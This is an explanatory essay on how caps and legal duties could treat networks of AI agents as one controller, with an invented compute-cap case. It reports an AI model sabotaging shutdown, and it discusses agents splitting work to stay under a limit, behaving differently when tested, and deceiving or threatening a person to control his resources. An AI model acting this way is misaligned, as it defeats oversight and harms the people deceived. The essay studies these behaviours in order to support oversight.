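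Grouping agents by goal works for deterrence, but a limit on resources may need a different grouping. Two agents with the same goal may pose little joint risk if neither can use the other's resources, while two with different goals may be dangerous if one person controls both. Goals are also hard to observe. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that two instances can behave alike while pursuing different goals, or differently while pursuing the same one.

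Arbel and colleagues cite experiments by Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when the prompt said that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again. They infer that some models may extend self-interested concern to their copies. This inference is shaky, because the warning also draws attention to self-preservation, and the models may have reacted to that.

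### A company run by AIs

Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, which humans would own and AIs would run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued, and it would have to disclose its owners. It would work as follows:

1. The owner gives a managing AI the master key, a secret code that proves an instruction comes from the A-corp.
2. The manager issues tokens with narrower powers. One copy might have permission to inspect network settings, and another to spend up to $100.
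3. A bank or supplier checks each token against a public registry before it deals with the agent.
4. If something goes wrong, an investigator follows the tokens back to the master key and the human owners.

The law would attribute anything an agent did with a valid token to the A-corp. The A-corp could not object that a subagent had exceeded its instructions, because the subagent would have no separate legal existence.

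For thick identity, Arbel and colleagues rely on incentives. An AI needs money and computing power for almost any goal, and the A-corp would hold both, so a manager that gives broad powers to an AI with different goals could lose everything. In their example, an AI booking a flight to Istanbul might let a copy booking a flight to Copenhagen look up taxis to the airport, but not spend money freely. They expect badly organised A-corps to run out of resources, leaving those that behave like a single agent.

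The tracing system is the stronger half of the proposal, since businesses already use similar keys and tokens. Nobody has tested whether A-corps would become coherent agents. Arbel and colleagues draw an analogy with human firms, but many firms survive for decades with managers who put their own interests first.

They also respond to the objection that they treat AIs like people, saying that penalties require only that an AI changes its behaviour when the consequences change, not that it feels fear. Another objection is that an AI could behave well until its A-corp had made it powerful enough to stop doing so. They reply that the A-corp would gather its resources where courts could see and seize them, and that other A-corps would have reasons to resist a rogue one. This assumes that officials would notice in time and that the other A-corps would not have the same goals. A further objection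 is that AIs might come to control much of the economy. They reply that governments could tax A-corps and redistribute the money.

If a limit applied to each A-corp, an AI's owner could also avoid it by registering several and keeping each below the limit. Arbel and colleagues reply that registration and capital would cost money, and that AT&T has not created millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers. But AT&T has had little to gain from doing so. Businesses that could multiply their US surtax exemptions by splitting up had much more reason to do it. A registry of A-corps would make their common owners easier to find, but officials would still need rules for attributing one A-corp's holdings to another.

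Argentina may try a simpler version. On May 29, 2026, its government sent Congress a bill to create "automated companies" run entirely by AI agents, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*. The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that legal personhood would give AI a master key to financial, economic and political systems. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib answer in the post that AI agents are entering those systems anyway, and that the law can control a registered company more easily than an anonymous agent.

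They still find the bill inadequate. It requires an automated company to pay from its assets for harm its agents cause, and to put "Automatizada" in its name. But it doesn't require a registry of keys or disclosure of owners, so a victim might have a right to compensation without knowing which company to sue.

O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, suggests that the law could impose duties on AI agents without giving them rights. He notes that the law may then need a doctrine for when several instances of the same or similar models count as one actor, but he does not propose one.

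### Identifiers and records

A less ambitious proposal, made in *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), is to give each running instance, roughly one chat session, its own ID. The ID could link to the instances that created it and those it created. If an agent used several companies' models to make scam calls, the police could follow these links from a call back to the original agent and its user.

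People could break the links in several ways:

- A user can copy the contents of one session into a new one by hand.
- A user can write a program that combines the outputs of two instances. The companies that run the instances may not detect the larger system.
- Someone can lend an ID, or pass on whatever they obtained with it.
- A person who runs a model on their own computer may have no company to issue an ID.

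A company could look for similar inputs across one user's sessions, but Chan and colleagues would reserve this invasive check for high-stakes uses. They recommend limited experiments with IDs, for instance when AI systems make large payments.

Existing credentials do not provide the same links. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, explain that an access token for one online service does not show what the agent does elsewhere or connect a subagent to the agent that created it. Internet addresses can change, and several users can share one. *AID-1* (2026), a work-in-progress draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, states that model names, credentials and keys do not by themselves establish who an agent is or what authority it has.

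Certificates could add information about an agent, such as how much autonomy its user has given it, but their value depends on who issues them. Chan, Wei and their co-authors give the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices but often did not check them. One study found that websites with its certificate were less trustworthy than those without.

Records are poorest where work passes between companies. In a post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, Anita Srinivasan describes one company's agent handing a task to a second company's agent, which then calls on a third company's. California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, prevents defendants from arguing that an AI caused harm autonomously, but it does not specify which of the three companies is responsible. Srinivasan wants regulators to require a log of every handoff that records which agent acted,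 its instructions, its output and its developer.

She also suggests that legislators consider presuming that the developer of the coordinating agent bears primary responsibility, unless the developer shows otherwise. This would give developers a reason to keep good logs. But the presumption could be unfair to the developer of a general-purpose agent, because the customer who set up the agent may know far more about what it was doing.

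### Five questions about an AI agent

The legal tests for companies suggest five questions an official could ask about AI agents. These questions are inferences from the tests, not a published proposal. The table shows which kinds of evidence come from published proposals and which are also inferences.

| Legal criterion | Question about the agent | Evidence in published proposals | Further evidence, by inference |
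|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Who holds its credentials and pays for its computing power? | Keys, tokens and a registry (Arbel and colleagues) | Billing records |
| Power | Who can direct or stop it? | Logs of instructions at each handoff (Srinivasan) | A trial order to stop |
| Benefit | Whose goal do its results serve? | Logs of outputs (Srinivasan) | Records of who used the results |
| Concert | Did the agents communicate about what to do? | Logs of handoffs (Srinivasan) | Shared notes, and trials with communication cut off |
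| Purpose | Does the arrangement have a use apart from staying under the limit? | None | Trials with a higher limit |

Ownership is the easiest to check, because the compute provider knows which account pays. Like OFAC's 50 percent rule, an ownership test misses entities that take orders from another entity that doesn't own them. For example, a subagent may follow the first agent's instructions while running on another company's account.

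To test whether the first agent has power over a subagent, an investigator can read the subagent's instructions and find out who could change them. In a controlled trial, the investigator could also have the first agent order the subagent to stop and see whether it does. As in a CFIUS review, this power would count even if the first agent had never used it. The trial would miss control over a subagent that ignores new orders, like Armstrong's second robot, so the investigator also needs to know who wrote the original instructions.

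Benefit by itself is weaker evidence of control, because every supplier's work benefits a customer. The current American accounting test also requires power. Benefit is more useful as evidence about an AI agent when the agent's instructions are missing. If all of a subagent's results go to one other agent and nobody else uses them, the two are probably working together.

To check whether agents are acting in concert, a company that runs all of them can search their messages and shared files. This is much harder when different companies run the agents. Chan, Wei and their co-authors think that certifying whether an agent has ever interacted with another specific agent could be possible but impractical or invasive. Alternatively, researchers could give the agents the same tasks with and without a way to communicate. If their actions fit together only when they can communicate, they are probably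 coordinating through that channel.

Purpose may be easier to test for AI agents than for taxpayers. In *PepsiCo*, the Australian judges had to imagine what contract the companies would otherwise have signed. Researchers can run an AI agent again with the same task and a limit ten times higher. If it then stops using a subagent, the limit was probably its reason for using one. They would have to repeat the trial many times, because an agent's choices may vary between runs. A capable agent might also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

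Comparing weights does not directly answer any of the five questions. Researchers have linked patterns of activity inside a model to traits such as sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. Similar methods might eventually help identify goals, but two sycophantic agents may still have different goals.

### A cap of 100 units

The following invented case applies these questions. A research institute forbids any AI agent to control more than 100 units of computing power without human approval, so that no agent can run a project too large for the staff to check. One agent, the planner, uses 40 units itself and gets other work done in three ways:

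- Five copies of the planner use 10 units each on the planner's account.
- A subagent from another developer uses 20 units on that developer's account. The planner gives it tasks and can stop it.
- A small data firm, working as a contractor, uses 15 of its own units to process results for a fee. It decides how to do the work and can refuse a job.

A hospital with no connection to the institute also runs copies of the planner's model, which use 30 units.

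| Test | What the official counts | Total | Over the cap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent separately | The planner | 40 | No |
| Ownership | The planner and its five copies | 90 | No |
| Ownership and power | The same, plus the subagent | 110 | Yes |
| Ownership, power and benefit | The same, plus the contractor | 125 | Yes |
| Same weights only | The planner, its five copies and the hospital's copies | 120 | Yes |

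The official can stop at 110. The planner is already over the cap, so nobody needs to decide whether the contractor counts.

If the subagent starts agents of its own, the official should repeat the power test for each of them, much as OFAC follows ownership from one company to the next. But computing power is easier to divide than control of a company. If the subagent also uses 200 units for other customers, who direct that work themselves, the official should still count only the 20 it uses for the planner.

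A test based on weights gives 120 units. This correctly indicates a breach, but for the wrong reason, because the test counts copies that the planner cannot direct and omits a subagent that it can direct. If the planner had only its five copies, it would control 90 units and comply with the cap, but the test would still give 120 and wrongly indicate a breach.

If the planner drops the subagent, it matters whether the contractor is counted, because the planner and its copies use 90 units and the contractor brings the total to 105. A power test excludes the contractor because the contractor can refuse the work, while a benefit test includes it. The institute wants to keep projects small enough to check, so it matters whether the contractor checks its own work or runs whatever the planner sends.

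The official should also ask why the planner hired the contractor. If the contractor has a specialised tool that the planner lacks, the hire looks like an ordinary purchase. It looks more like avoidance if the planner had just reached 90 units and paid the contractor twice the usual price for work that its own copies could have done. A trial with a cap of 1,000 units would help distinguish an ordinary purchase from avoidance.

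### Copies that act alike without contact

The hospital's copies could still affect the institute. Suppose both organisations' agents read that computing power will soon be scarce, and all of them reserve extra capacity on the same morning. They exchanged no messages, but their common training led them to the same decision.

The EU test for concerted practices requires contact, which would be absent if AI copies coordinated without communicating, just as it is when petrol stations only watch each other's prices. Copies of one model may be able to coordinate this way more easily than firms can, because each can predict the others by considering what it would do itself. O'Keefe expects that AI agents might soon reason almost perfectly about what their copies are thinking.

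In an experiment, researchers could tell the planner that the hospital had switched to a different model. If the planner then chose differently, it had probably been relying on the hospital's copies to act as it did. If it made the same choice, it was probably just responding to the news.

Even in the first case, the official should not add the hospital's 30 units to the institute's total, because the institute cannot tell those copies what to do. The shared model still creates a risk, but a limit on how many essential services may depend on one model would address it more directly. The official does not need evidence of communication between the five copies on the planner's account, because the account already links them.

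### When a person is the real controller

Testing only for links between agents can miss that one person controls them. Suppose Mei, a researcher at the institute, runs two planners, neither of which has any information about the other. Each controls 70 units, so neither is over the cap, but Mei controls 140. The official should attribute both planners' units to Mei if the rule exists to limit what one person can do, but two separate projects may be acceptable if it exists to keep each project small enough to check.

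An identifier could quickly reveal that Mei ran both planners, which logs of only the agents' messages would not show. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) describes identifiers that connect an action to the agent and to its user, developer and deployer (the organisation that runs the agent).

The opposite mistake would be to treat Mei as the only controller because she can switch the planners off. Arbel and colleagues point out that most software engineers let an agent finish its work in its own way and intervene only if they dislike the result. CFIUS can find that several investors control the same business, and an official could likewise count the 70 units towards both the planner's limit and Mei's. The overlap between the two totals is harmless as long as the official compares each with its own limit.

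### Persuasion without direction

Suppose the planner convinces Tom, an analyst at another laboratory, that a problem deserves his attention, and he spends 25 of his own units on it. They have communicated, and his results help the planner, so the tests for concert and benefit both suggest counting his 25 units. But the planner cannot make Tom continue if he wants to stop.

The official should leave them out. Otherwise any convincing argument could count as control, which would give the institute a reason to stop its agents from talking to outsiders. The SEC's guidance on shareholder groups similarly lets investors exchange views without becoming a group.

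A threat would change the answer, because Tom would no longer be free to refuse. Deception could change it too. If the planner tells Tom that a program models the weather when it actually carries out part of the planner's project, Tom has agreed only to run a weather model. The planner has decided what Tom's 25 units do, so the official should count them.
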